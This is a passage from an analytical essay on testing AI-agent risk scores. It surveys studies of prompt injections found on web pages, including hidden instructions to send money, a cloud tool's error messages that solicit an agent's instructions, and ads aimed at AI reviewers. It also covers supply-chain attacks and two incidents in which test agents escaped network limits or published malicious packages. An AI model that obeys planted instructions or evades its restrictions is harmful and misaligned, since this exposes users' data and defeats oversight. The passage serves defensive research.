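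That would cover attempts, but to test a whole score, researchers would also need each agent's score, tools, permissions and model version on a known date, and a record of every later incident and its cost. They would need the same records for agents that had no incidents so that they could calculate a rate.

Testing whether the scores predict harm would require a lot of agents. Suppose 2% of the worse-scoring half suffer an incident each year and 1% of the better-scoring half do. A company with 100 agents would expect 1.5 incidents a year, far too few to reveal the difference. A one-year study would need about 2,300 agents in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies could run that study alone, so most would have to pool their records.

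Acting on the scores makes it harder to test how well they predict harm. If a company first fixes the agents with the worst scores, those agents may end up with fewer incidents than the rest, and the scores will look wrong. The test therefore needs records of what the company fixed and when.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Several groups have started to collect part of this evidence by searching web pages for hidden instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. Two further searches of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

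Most of these had a purpose other than hijacking an agent for gain. Site owners had placed 78% of them on their own sites, often to spoil the output of programs that copy web content, forbid reuse or expose bots. Another 1,521 tried to promote a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 tried to steal data.

These counts give a rough estimate of $n$ for ordinary browsing. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would meet an injected page about once every three and a half years. The 13 attempts at data theft were on ten pages, so the agent would meet one of those pages about once in 3,300 years. Real exposure could be much higher, because agents don't read pages at random and attackers can steer them. The search also missed unfamiliar wording, most non-English text, pages behind a login and anything a site shows only to AI agents. It didn't cover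 email, the channel EchoLeak used.

Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. The closed models followed the hidden instruction in 0.6% of runs and the smallest open models in 4.2%. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% when the software reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that text is hidden. Part of the difference came from models that failed on the longer HTML input. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway. None of these models had tools, so the test didn't measure harmful actions.

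*AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search by Google, which found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise may be from a very small base. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few used the stronger techniques that researchers had already published.

Security companies describe more alarming cases. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in use. Unit 42 also classes 14.2% of the injections it detected as attempts to destroy data, while destructive commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages cover. It grades severity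 by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which attacks succeed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports on ten cases from another security company, Forcepoint. One page tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 describes a page with the same amount and payment service, so the two companies may have found the same injection, and adding up their cases could count it twice. The Infosecurity article names no victims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling.

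In a December 2026 case, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The messages asked for the user's login name, the address of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and tools. Alibaba Cloud said the messages were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. There is no evidence that any agent complied. An assessor would probably have classed the tool as an approved supplier and rated it much less risky than a public inbox.

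These reports show that people are planting injections and that a few of those people want money or data. They don't give a rate of successful takeovers, so they can't show whether any score predicts which agents get taken over.

### Supply-chain attacks and agents without attackers

Neelou and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that confirmed incidents cluster in the supply chain, meaning the connectors, marketplaces, software packages and platforms that agents depend on. Attacks in which hidden text leads an agent to a harmful action had mostly come from laboratories and hired testers. The web searches found many injections and no confirmed victims, which is consistent with this.

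OWASP's list of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026 only partly supports the claim. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced in partnership with OWASP, highlights three cases. One is an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 software packages and a later wave put backdoors in 32 more. The malware also exploited configuration files for coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor.

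The other two cases had no outside attacker. OpenAI's test agents got around their network restrictions and ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Claude agent under evaluation published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Reachability and takeover rate would not have predicted either incident, because nobody hijacked the agents. Potential impact is still relevant, since the agents in both cases could reach systems outside their tests.

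The distinction between supply-chain attacks and prompt injections is partly a matter of labeling. For agents that control a whole computer, Neelou and colleagues' strongest real-world evidence is a campaign of malicious skills that were installed hundreds of thousands of times and led to large thefts. They count it as a marketplace attack, but a skill can consist of text that the agent loads into its prompt, as in OpenClaw, so the same incident could count as a prompt injection.

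Investigators can also find malicious packages more easily than prompt injections, because a package is a file they can download, compare and count. A hostile email may sit unnoticed in one inbox. If it hijacks an agent that acts under the user's own login, as many do, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the user. The small number of confirmed prompt injections is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, although it is some evidence against a large wave of damaging takeovers.

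### Flaws that nobody looked for

Uneven scrutiny also distorts comparisons between agents. If researchers have found 16 of a popular coding agent's 20 serious flaws but only six of an obscure rival's 60, a score that counts known flaws will rank the popular agent as more dangerous. OpenClaw's 470 advisories in eleven weeks partly reflect how many people were examining it.

Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". But AIRQ itself adds points to an agent's attack-surface score for published attacks, so the agents that researchers study most can get worse ratings on that axis.

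The absence of recorded incidents is stronger evidence that an agent is safe if people have tried to attack it. If nobody has, the true success rate of attacks is unknown. Assessors can therefore record how much testing each agent has had. For an untested agent, the success rate of attacks on similar agents is a better starting estimate than zero.

Uneven monitoring can also make a poor score look accurate. A company that monitors its high-scoring agents more closely will find more of their incidents, even if the low-scoring agents have just as many. A fair test requires monitoring both groups equally, or at least examining a random sample of low-scoring agents as thoroughly as the high-scoring ones.

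### Scores that go out of date

Even an accurate score describes an agent only as it was on the day of the assessment. Neelou and colleagues describe how automated workflows grow over months as staff add connectors and exceptions, until nobody understands the whole. The vendor may also change the product, or the operator may switch to a new model version with a different takeover rate.

Neelou and colleagues recommend rescoring after every major release and auditing every quarter. A quarterly audit alone can leave a score wrong most of the time. Suppose changes that affect the score happen at random, $\lambda$ times a month on average, and the owner rescores the agent every $T$ months. The share of the time that the score is up to date is

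$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

With one such change a month and a review every three months, this is about 32%. Monthly reviews raise it to 63%. Rescoring whenever a tool, permission or model version changes would raise it further, and an inventory such as AgentRiskBOM could trigger the rescoring.

That wouldn't catch changes in attackers' methods. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 could have kept the same settings from July to September 2026 and still become easier to hijack, because newer attacks apparently doubled the model's measured takeover rate. EPSS handles this for software flaws by recalculating its scores every day, which it can do because its sensors keep supplying new data on attacks.
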